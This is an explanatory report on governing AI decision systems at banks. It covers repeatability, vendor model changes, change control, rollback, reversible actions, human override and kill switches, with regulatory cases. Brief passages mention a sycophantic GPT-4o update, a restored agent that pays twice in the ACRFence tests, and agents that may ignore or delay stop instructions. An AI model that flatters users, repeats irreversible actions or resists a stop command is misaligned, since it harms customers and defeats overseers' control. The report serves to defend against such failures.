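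For a bank, it matters more whether the decision repeats. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 94% to 95% of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, which includes the inputs and results of each tool call. Three completely different paths would score 33%, so agreement on paths was poor. In one case, all three runs escalated the problem to a person, but one had worded a search slightly differently and missed a summary of 50 earlier cases.

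Harder judgements are less repeatable. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether investment returns in simulated data were predictable, and two runs on identical data produced different judgements 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model.

Averages are much more stable than individual outputs. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) compared two runs that each produced about 840 economic scenarios. Only 53% of the inflation figures matched exactly, but the average inflation shock was 0.842 percentage points in one run and 0.845 in the other. Stable averages are good enough for a risk report, but not for a decision to hold a customer's payment, which depends on a single output.

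Some vendors don't let a bank set the temperature to zero. The GPT-5 models in the scenario study accepted only a temperature of 1, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its interface.

A bank that runs an open model on its own servers can make the model's answers more repeatable. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Holding constant the choices that normally vary with the batch of requests made the output exactly repeatable and increased response time per word by 4 to 17%. This worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not prevent repeatability. But the guarantee holds only while the software version, hardware and settings stay the same, so a bank that wanted to rerun March's payment decision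 in three years' time would need to preserve all of them.

The bank should also test any such guarantee. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in the repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The mismatches were in the raw numbers behind each word, and they do not always change the text.

### When the vendor changes the model

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after that. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired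 models and hopes to make them available again one day, but a bank that has to answer a complaint now cannot use them.

Sixty days may be too short to replace a model properly. In the earlier example, it took about 200 days of a 1% live release to show whether the new system caught more fraud. The bank therefore needs to start testing a successor before the vendor announces a retirement date. It should also rerun its disputed and most serious cases while the old model is still available, and save the results.

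Running the same prompt on a different model can change the scores a great deal. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's comparison, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the same calls was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for the share of specific words in a text, even though the prompt gave an explicit counting rule. About a third of the variation in scores came from some models consistently scoring higher than others. The models were inexpensive ones from late 2025, and newer models narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If a replacement model scores every payment 0.03 higher, a threshold of 0.90 will catch payments that used to score 0.87. A new model therefore counts as a new version and has to pass the gates again with its own threshold.

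Vendors can also change a model without changing its name. Badagi and colleagues warn that a vendor's update can silently alter behaviour across every prompt in an application. The bank can't hash a model that runs on the vendor's servers, but it can send the model the same 500 test payments every day and compare the decisions. If about 10 decisions normally change from one day to the next and one day 60 change, staff should investigate, even if the vendor hasn't announced an update.

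### Who may change a live model

Change control should prevent anyone from altering a live system alone. One person proposes a change, a second person who understands it approves it, and separate software installs the approved version. Knight Capital had no second person check its 2012 installation. Developers have no standing permission to edit the live system. For an urgent repair at night, the bank can grant temporary access and have someone review the change in the morning.

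The bank then has to confirm that the live system is the one the reviewer approved. Software hashes every component that the bank controls at approval, then recalculates the hashes on the live servers every hour and compares them with the originals. The comparison must include thresholds and other settings stored in databases, because changing these can change a decision even when the code stays the same.

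A January 2025 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes a weakness of this kind at Two Sigma, an investment manager that trades with computer models. Many staff could alter settings that live models read from a database. Employees had recognised by March 2019 that the models were vulnerable to unauthorised changes, but Two Sigma did not address the problem until August 2023.

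The SEC accuses Jian Wu, then a modeller at Two Sigma, of secretly altering at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). According to the SEC, the changes made the models largely copy other Two Sigma models, but Wu told the firm that their forecasts were unique and received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. Copied forecasts are dangerous because a firm that combines many models may treat them as independent evidence and make a larger trade than it otherwise would.

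The SEC says the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost certain clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. Federal prosecutors charged Wu in September 2025.

A second reviewer who saw only the code would have missed a change to a database setting. An hourly comparison that included the database could have raised an alarm in November 2021, as long as Wu could not edit the list of approved hashes. Two Sigma could also have checked whether forecasts from supposedly different models had begun to move together.

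The same people must not be able to rewrite the decision records, which can happen even without bad intent. In Khatchadourian's earlier study, the test software rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had varied and left the tool results blank, so nobody could later check what evidence the agent had used. QuantHarness, the trading-strategy system built by Mao and colleagues, lets later analyses read a run's records but not modify them.

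A bank can store its records where staff can add entries but not edit them, and enter corrections as new entries. It can also include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone with full access could still recalculate the whole chain, so the bank should send the latest hash to an outside party every day.

### When the bank has to delete the record

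Records that nobody can edit conflict with privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK equivalent, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Customers can ask a bank to erase their data, although there are exceptions, such as when another law requires the bank to keep it. A payment record also contains data about the payee, who may not be a customer, and a model's prompt may include private messages.

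A good compromise is to keep the full record of every payment until the period for complaints and legal claims has passed, then delete the personal details and retain the release number, score and action. Keeping full records only for held payments would reduce the amount of personal data, but the bank would have nothing to examine when a customer reported a fraud that the system had let through. After the personal details are deleted, the bank can still count how many payments a release held, but it can't rerun any of them. It also needs to decide in advance whether it may use old payments to test new systems, since that is a different purpose from answering a complaint.

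The bank can delete customer details without breaking the chain of hashes if it encrypts each customer's details with a separate key and calculates the chain from the encrypted text. When the details are due for deletion, the bank destroys the key and any backup copies, which makes the details unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Replacing an account number with its hash would not be enough, because a UK account number has eight digits and a computer can try all 100 million possibilities within seconds.

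## What can a rollback undo?

When a new version starts making bad decisions, the bank has to stop it, restore a version that works and deal with the decisions already made. These are separate jobs. Suppose a fault begins at 9:00, and the bank stops the new version at 9:52 and has the old one running by 10:10. Someone still has to release the rent payment that the new version held at 9:15.

### How many cases a fault reaches

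The expected number of wrong decisions is

N = r × s × e × t

Here *r* is the number of decisions per minute, *s* the share that the new version makes, *e* the added error rate and *t* the number of minutes it takes to detect the fault and revert. The bank handles about 694 payments a minute. If a fault makes the new version wrongly hold an extra 5% of payments and the bank takes 70 minutes to detect and revert it, a full release causes 694 × 1 × 0.05 × 70, or about 2,430, wrong holds, while a 1% release causes about 24.

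Noticing the fault may take up much of the 70 minutes. Suppose an alarm sounds when the system has held more than 4% of payments over the past hour. If the hold rate jumps from 0.5% to 5.5%, the hourly average takes 42 minutes to pass 4%. Staff then need 10 minutes to decide and 18 to restore the old version. The table shows how many wrong holds the bank could avoid at full release.

| Procedure | Minutes of bad decisions | Wrong holds |
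|---|---:|---:|
| Hourly alarm, new version runs until the old one is ready | 70 | 2,430 |
| Hourly alarm, new version stops as soon as staff decide | 52 | 1,810 |
| Five-minute alarm, new version runs until the old one is ready | 31.5 | 1,090 |
| Five-minute alarm, new version stops as soon as staff decide | 13.5 | 470 |

The five-minute alarm would not work in a 1% release because the new version would decide only about 35 payments in that time. Two holds would set off the alarm, and a healthy system would trigger it by chance about four times a day. A small release therefore needs a longer window, which increases *t* and offsets some of the benefit of the smaller share.

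Faults that nobody notices right away are worse. Suppose the new version holds the usual number of payments but misses all the fraud, including the 80 cases a day it should catch. If customers' reports take two weeks to reveal the problem, the bank misses about 1,120 extra frauds at full release and about 11 at a 1% release. Restoring the old version ten minutes faster would make almost no difference.

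*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, found that engineers resolved 15.2% of generative-AI incidents with a rollback. These incidents took 72% longer to mitigate on average than those in other services. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% for other services. Monitoring has probably improved since. Most of the generative-AI incidents were slow or failed services, and only 14.5% involved invalid output. At a bank, a wrong decision is likely to be harder to spot than a service that has stopped responding.

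OpenAI finished rolling back its sycophantic GPT-4o update about five days after starting to release it. The rollback itself took only one of those days. OpenAI says it needed the full day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It had first changed the model's instructions, a sensible stopgap that reduced the harm in the meantime.

### From the alarm to the restored version

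The bank should write down what will trigger a rollback and who can order it. Lonkar recommends an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop. For example, the payments manager on duty could be allowed to order a rollback whenever the hold rate passes 4%, without calling a meeting or knowing the cause.

Payments keep arriving while staff restore the old version, so the bank has to decide what to do with them. About 12,500 arrive during the 18-minute gap, including one or two frauds. Holding them all would delay five times as many payments as the fault did. Releasing them all would let the frauds through, plus any that criminals attempted after noticing the gap. The bank would do better to keep the old system running alongside the new one, ready to take over at once, or to release small payments and hold only large ones.

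Lonkar advises treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction to bring back an old prompt. The rollback package may include the earlier configuration, tool versions, feature flags (settings that turn functions on or off), routing settings and any steps needed to convert stored data.

A fault can persist in the data after a rollback removes the code that caused it. Suppose the new version marked each customer whose payment it held as "recently suspected of fraud", and the old version treats that mark as a warning sign. Once restored, the old version may hold the same customers' next payments. Returning the whole database to its state at 9:00 would erase the records of about 48,600 payments made since, so the bank has to find and remove the false marks instead.

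Before the old version takes over, staff should confirm that every server has the same code and settings, then test that version on payments whose correct treatment they know. Some of these payments should date from after the new release, because other systems may now send inputs that the old version has never processed. Knight Capital had this problem when it restored an older version of its software.

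### Knight Capital's rollback

In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders starting on 1 August. Its order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market to fill them. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code but still started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

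Power Peg also no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete. It had originally done so by counting the shares already traded, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

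When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions (shares it had sold without owning) of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

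The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old code, including Power Peg, but orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The old code had been harmless in July because nothing switched Power Peg on. To restore it safely on 1 August, Knight would also have had to clear the flag or reject the orders that carried it.

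If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the rollback raised the share of orders exposed to the fault from one-eighth to 100%. The SEC does not report when the rollback was attempted or how much money was lost as a result.

Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions were collecting, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about one second. Knight's main risk monitor depended on people watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

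Knight had received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for breaching its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

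### What the Knight case can teach

The engineer John Allspaw argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* that nobody should treat the SEC's order as an accident analysis. The SEC had to establish whether Knight broke its rules, which meant listing what Knight failed to do. An accident investigator would ask why each action made sense to the people involved. For example, they would ask what convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had seen the same emails on days when nothing was wrong, and why the team thought removing the new code would help. The order contains no answers to these questions, and US electronic trading had no independent investigator comparable to the one for aviation accidents.

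Allspaw also warns that a huge loss makes earlier decisions look worse than they were. He asks whether readers would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if it had lost $1,000. He points out that it is unsurprising for engineers to try rolling back to the last working version after a bad release.

A reader replying under the name JC objects that it did not take hindsight to see the need for limits. In 2010, well before the accident, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring automatic checks on orders before they reached the market. Allspaw answers that the rule leaves firms to decide which limits are "appropriate". This is a fair point about where to set a limit, but it doesn't explain why a limit could not stop an order.

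Allspaw's objection does weaken some popular lessons. Nobody outside Knight knows how many messages like the 97 emails staff received every day, so outsiders can't easily judge whether staff should have read them. A second technician might have found the missed server, but might also have trusted the same misleading evidence as the first.

The lessons that still hold are based on how the software worked, not on what anyone should have known. The old code was unsafe with the new orders. A control that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it would have detected the fault whatever its cause, and a working limit would have contained it. A team can also stop a system before understanding the problem, but it needs at least some understanding to choose the right repair.

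SMARS was conventional software, but a fraud system could fail in a similar way. Suppose the old version scores payments from 0 to 1 and holds those at 0.90 or above, while the new version writes scores from 0 to 100 into the same field. If the bank restores the old hold rule but leaves the new scores in place, it will hold nearly every payment, including a low-risk one with a score of 3. AI also makes the fault harder to recognise, since a model that scores payments to new payees slightly too high doesn't produce a flood of orders as SMARS did. If the AI system is an agent, the bank has to restore its memory as well.

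### Restoring an agent

Many agent tools let a user return to a checkpoint, a saved state from which the agent can try again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has from the changes it has made in the world. An operator can always remove later information by cutting it from the agent's working text, but whether an action can be reversed depends on the action.

According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback must also remove the agent's abandoned steps from the session history, undo additions to its long-term memory and clear leftover data from the server that runs the model. If a faulty payment agent has written "this customer often pays scammers" into its memory and the rollback leaves the note there, the restored version may read it and hold the customer's next payment.

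Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an action. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a language model and a simulated bank. The agent created a reference number and sent $500. A later step crashed, and the agent's software restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then sent the money again with a different reference number. The bank rejects duplicate references, but it accepted the second payment because the number was new. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one.

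The researchers placed the checkpoint immediately before the payment, so the ten-out-of-ten result doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. But they also found user or developer reports of related faults, such as repeated tool calls, in 12 widely used agent tools. Checking the reference number usually works because conventional software normally sends the same request when it retries, whereas a language model writes the request again from scratch.

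A bank can prevent most of these duplicates by not letting the agent choose the reference number. tianpan.co's *The Agent Backfill Problem*, a practitioner's essay, recommends deriving the number from the decision's identifier and the type of action. If the agent pays invoice 812 and then restarts from a checkpoint, the second request carries the same reference as the first, and the payment service refuses it. The service has to store its list of used references somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

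Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible method. Software would record every irreversible action, and a second language model would compare each later request with the record. If a new request meant the same thing as a recorded one, the agent would receive the original response without a second payment. If the recipient had changed, the software would block the request until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. The researchers have not yet tested this method, and the second model could misjudge a request, so a fixed reference seems safer for payments.

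Other tools record how to undo each action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which saves a compensating action for each change to an outside system and runs it during a rollback. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds. Of the 435 works on long-running agents in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. The survey recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If the bank later finds that an entry on its fraud list was wrong, it can then look up each payment the agent held because of that entry.

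### Which financial actions are reversible

| Action | What the bank can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment | Release it within minutes | A late fee, a missed house completion |
| Refuse a loan | Reopen the application | A dearer loan from another lender, a lost home |
| Send a payment | Ask the receiving bank to return it | A recipient who has already withdrawn the money |
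| Execute a trade | Make the opposite trade | The change in price, fees, effects on other traders |

Making the opposite trade closes a position but doesn't recover any money lost. If a faulty system buys 10,000 shares at $10.05 and the firm sells them at $9.98, the firm loses $700 plus fees. A large sale may push the price down further. An exchange can cancel some trades at plainly wrong prices, but a firm can't count on that when the price was normal and only the decision was bad.

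The law limits what a bank can recover once a payment has been sent. Under New York's commercial code, a sender can cancel a payment that the recipient's bank has accepted only if that bank agrees or a payment network rule allows it (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025). The payment must also have been unauthorised, a duplicate, too large or addressed to someone not entitled to it. The agent's second $500 payment would qualify as a duplicate. If it were cancelled, the recipient's bank could recover the money only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows.

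Instant payments leave less time to intervene. According to Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*, the Federal Reserve recognises that irrevocable, real-time payments can pose a challenge. The law firm McGlinchey explains that FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, follows rules that incorporate the same model code as New York's law. Federal consumer law may also apply, and it prevails where it conflicts with those rules.

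A bank can easily release a held payment, but compensation for the delay may fall far short of the harm. Suppose a New York bank breaches its duty by sending a business's $300,000 payment a day late, and the business loses a property deal. *Liability for Late or Improper Execution or Failure to Execute Payment Order* (2026), another section of the state's code, requires the bank to pay interest for the delay, about $41 at 5% a year. The bank owes damages for the lost deal only if it expressly agreed to cover them. A bank that counted only its legal liability would therefore underestimate the harm from wrong holds.

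A bank that suspects fraud can limit the harm of a mistake by choosing the most easily reversible action that will stop the fraud. Wells Fargo did the opposite, according to a *Consent Order* (2022) from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). From at least 2011 to October 2016, when the bank believed that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the customer's whole account and any others the customer held. It relied largely on an automated system that flagged suspicious accounts for employees to review. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average.

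Wells Fargo later began using milder restrictions when they were enough, such as holding only the suspicious deposit. It agreed to pay over $160 million to more than a million affected customers, an average of roughly $160 each. That may be generous for someone who had a second account elsewhere, but very little for a customer who missed a rent payment. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings, except those establishing the agency's jurisdiction.

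### Finding and compensating the people affected

After the 70-minute fault, the bank's decision records would show about 2,670 holds by the faulty version, including about 240 that the bank would normally have made. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 220 hours. It would be quicker to run the restored version on the original inputs, release the payments it would have let through and send the rest to staff. Before releasing a payment, the bank should check that the customer still wants it to go. Someone whose rent payment was held at 9:15 may have paid from another account by 11:00, and releasing the held payment would then pay the landlord twice.

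The bank also has to check versions other than the one that triggered the alert. In 2018, Wells Fargo disclosed that an error in a tool for assessing struggling mortgage borrowers had overstated attorneys' fees, which led it to wrongly refuse to change some borrowers' loan terms. According to the radio station WFAE, it first estimated that the error had affected 625 customers, 400 of whom had lost their homes. Those cases dated from before October 2015, when Wells Fargo corrected the error. A wider review then found a related error that had continued until April 2018, and the totals rose to 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

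According to the CFPB's order, Wells Fargo had known of the fee problem since late 2013. The bank concluded then that borrowers were not losing loan changes because of it and tried to correct the calculation, but found in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. By 2022, it was paying about $77.2 million to around 3,200 accounts with incorrect outcomes, a broader group than the 870. Rerunning past applications with the correct fees in 2013 would have tested whether borrowers were losing loan changes, and doing so again after the attempted correction could have shown that it had failed.

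Correcting the tool could not give 545 households their homes back. The bank apologized (Fortune, 2018) and offered compensation and free mediation (WFAE). For harm of this kind, a bank has to ask each person what happened next, because its own records end with the refusal or the foreclosure. A standard payment suits small, similar losses better, such as a late fee caused by holding a payment for an hour, because investigating each one would cost more than the fee.

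### When a new version disagrees with old decisions

A bank may also find doubtful decisions when nothing has broken. In the replay, the new fraud system would have released 1,500 payments a day that the old one held, or 135,000 over 90 days, almost all of them genuine. The essay on tianpan.co treats this as a problem the bank should settle before it upgrades, because the comparison produces a list of customers whom the old system may have treated wrongly.

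A disagreement between the two systems doesn't prove that the old one made a mistake, though. In the same replay, the new system held 980 genuine payments a day that the old one let through. Before contacting anyone, the bank needs to separate defects from differences in judgement. If the old system used another customer's data or miscalculated a fee, it made a mistake by the bank's own standards at the time, and the bank owes the customer a correction however it found the problem. If the new system makes better use of the same information, the old decision may have been reasonable when the bank made it. Compensating everyone in that position would also discourage the bank from improving its systems.

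Even a reasonable decision may deserve another look if it is still causing harm. A payment held for an hour last winter usually no longer matters, but an account may still be blocked, or a refused applicant may still need the loan. The bank could review the blocked account and invite the applicant to apply again, using current information. It generally can't cancel a loan that the old system approved just because the new one would have refused it, since the borrower still has a contract.

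The tianpan.co essay recommends sorting decisions in advance into those the company must revisit, those it may revisit and those it must not repeat. Sending an old payment again belongs in the last group, because the customer may have settled the bill months ago. The bank can still record what the new system would have done, as long as the test can't move money. The essay also recommends naming one person to decide which cases to reopen, with agreement from the legal and product teams. This is practical advice and not a legal test, but it is useful because engineers will see the list of disagreements first and usually have no authority to compensate anyone.

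## When can a person really override the system?

To roll back a faulty version or correct a single wrong decision, someone has to notice the problem and have the power to intervene. Suppose the new fraud system holds a customer's £240,000 house payment at 3:40 on a Friday afternoon, and the seller's solicitor needs the money by 4:00. An analyst at the bank can save the purchase only if six conditions are met.

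| What the analyst needs | How the override could fail |
|---|---|
| A signal | The payment is number 140 in a queue that ignores urgency. |
| Time | The review takes five minutes, and the analyst opens the case at 3:58. |
| Information | The screen shows a score of 0.93 but not that the payee is a solicitor. |
| Authority | Releases above £100,000 need a manager, who has gone home. |
| A working control | The release button depends on a server that is down. |
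| A safe fallback | Nobody has decided what happens to the payment if the analyst is still unsure at 4:00. |

Authority depends partly on attitude. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes it as the independence to question and challenge an AI system's outputs instead of deferring to them. The paper also relays a warning that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure the system caused. An analyst is in that position if they are answerable for wrongly held payments but can't release a large one.

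### Four ways to involve a person

The bank could have staff approve every hold, send them only selected cases, have them monitor the system as it runs, or give them a kill switch.

Approving all 4,500 daily holds would take 375 hours, or 54 shifts, the same as at the recommendation stage. Because payments arrive every day of the week, the bank would need about 75 full-time analysts, before allowing for holidays and sickness. That number assumes holds arrive at a steady rate. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the work would keep about 16 analysts on duty, who could clear 192 holds an hour. If a tenth of the day's holds arrived in the busiest hour, 258 would still be waiting at the end of it, and the last customer in the queue would wait another 80 minutes.

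Escalation cuts the caseload by sending people only the cases where their judgement is most likely to help. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a real card-fraud operation that scored transactions from 0 to 1,000. The software approved everything below 500 (82.1% of transactions) and rejected everything above 617 (3.2%), which left 14.7% for analysts. The same share of the bank's payments would be 147,000 a day, which would take 12,250 hours to review, so the bank would have to be far more selective. It might ask most customers whose payments are held to confirm them in its app, and send analysts only 900 cases a day, such as large payments and customers who may be talking to a fraudster. Reviewing those would take 75 hours a day.

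Escalation is weak because the system helps choose which of its own decisions people check. In the replay, it missed 20 of the day's 100 frauds, and if it gave those payments low scores, no analyst would see them. The bank can add a few hundred random payments to the queue, but only 20 of the 995,500 released payments were frauds, so the sample would rarely include one and analysts would mostly find other kinds of mistake.

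A person who monitors the system live watches overall figures, such as the hold rate and the number of complaints, because nobody can follow 694 payments a minute. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest this kind of oversight for fraud detection, since it doesn't slow every transaction. Live monitoring needs few people, although keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff.

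| Form of control | Daily caseload | Reaction time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every hold | 4,500 cases, 375 hours | Five minutes plus the queue | Fraud among released payments |
| Escalation | 900 cases, 75 hours | Five minutes plus a shorter queue | Mistakes that the system does not select |
| Live monitoring | Totals for 1,000,000 payments, 24 hours per post | Usually minutes after an alarm | Errors too few or too slow to change the totals |
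| Kill switch | No individual cases | Seconds after someone uses it | Everything that happens before then |

### How much time is there?

UK law gives the bank time for human review of some payments. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment by up to four business days, according to guidance from the FCA. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and it can delay the payment only if it needs more time to contact the customer or another relevant party, and only for as long as necessary. Only 80 of the new system's 4,500 daily holds are fraudulent, so a high score alone may be weak grounds for a long delay.

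EU instant payments leave no time for an analyst to step in. The money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour. A five-minute review would take 30 times that long, so software has to decide whether to send or refuse the payment. The bank can still involve the customer before the ten seconds begin, for example by showing a warning while they fill in the details. An analyst can also look at a refusal afterwards.

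Electronic trading is even faster. Knight Capital, whose main risk monitor relied on people, found that watching orders is a poor substitute for approving them.

A person is too slow to override the system if the harm exceeds what the firm can tolerate before they can stop it. If a fault does harm at a steady rate, the time available is the tolerable harm divided by that rate. A version of the fraud system that wrongly holds an extra 5% of payments affects about 35 customers a minute. If the bank can tolerate 500 wrong holds, it has about 14 minutes. The fastest manual procedure in the rollback example took 13.5 minutes, so a person could just manage it. If the bank can tolerate only 100, it has less than three minutes and needs software that stops the new version automatically.

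In fast settings, people still make the important decision, but in advance. A risk manager can spend a week studying past orders and then set the largest order that the software may send. The software applies that limit in milliseconds, at any hour, even during a crash. The limit will sometimes stop a legitimate order, so somebody must have the authority to approve exceptions. That person should not be the trader who is in a hurry to send the order.

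### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order-entry system had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

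The trader did check the size, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). But the price feed for the field they checked was unavailable, so the system substituted a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. Hard limits, which a trader could not override, triggered 65 of the warnings, and soft limits triggered the rest, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). (The authority, known as the PRA, supervises the financial soundness of UK banks and large investment firms.) The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without scrolling down.

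Scrolling might not have helped much, because the warning about the basket's total size gave no figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". A final confirmation box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
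| Hard limits stopped part of it at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended others after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest remained active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. At roughly $100 million a minute, it passed the trader's intended total in about 35 seconds. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

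Two teams should have been able to intervene. The desk that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to a covering desk at 8:48. The covering desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. Its staff called trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team emailed the covering desk at 9:31. By then the trader had found the mistake. At 9:07 a separate risk screen had shown a growing short position in European shares when the trader expected a long one. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, after several attempts.

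The FCA and the PRA fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. Both regulators called the lack of a hard limit on the value of a whole basket a central failure. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a limit in 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concludes that it would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the error. This limit would catch a repeat of the mistake, but it is about 69 times the order the trader meant to place, so smaller errors need other limits.

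Limits also go out of date. During the pandemic's market volatility in March 2020, Citigroup let prices move 15%, up from 5%, before suspending an order. Nobody reviewed the higher limit until after the error. A firm that loosens a limit in an emergency should set a date on which the old one returns unless someone renews the exception.

The damage here was done by a person who overrode correct warnings, and no AI system was at fault. A bank could easily recreate the problem by showing analysts hundreds of AI alerts with one button to dismiss them all. It would be safer to combine related alerts, list those with the most money at risk first, and make the person type the value of an unusually large order before sending it.

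### Kill switches

A person must be able to use a kill switch without relying on the system it stops. For the bank's fraud model, the switch could cut the connection between the model's scores and the software that holds payments. For an agent, it should revoke the passwords and permissions that the agent's tools need, because the agent may misinterpret a written instruction to stop or may not process the instruction until after it finishes a task.

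Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create a new problem. For example, the agent may have told a customer that a payment is blocked but not yet blocked it. Staff need a list of unfinished actions so that they can complete or cancel each one. This will matter more as agents work for longer without supervision. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that JPMorgan plans to deploy agents that can run for hours without human intervention, and that US bank examiners now ask about kill switches, backup plans and who may step in.

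As with a rollback, the bank has to decide before an incident who may stop the system. Corporate Compliance Insights makes the same point about shutting off AI models. The bank could require a second person to restart the system but not to stop it, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a delayed one. Separate switches for separate functions also help. Staff may hesitate to shut down all fraud checks over a problem with business payments, but a separate switch lets them return only those payments to the old system. The bank should then practise using the switches and measure how long it takes for every action to stop.

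Evidence on how many banks have such controls is poor, despite one widely quoted survey figure. On 28 May 2026, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services to banks, published a survey of 230 US banking professionals. When asked which part of responding to an AI incident their institution was least prepared for, 37.83% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, for a total of about 72%.

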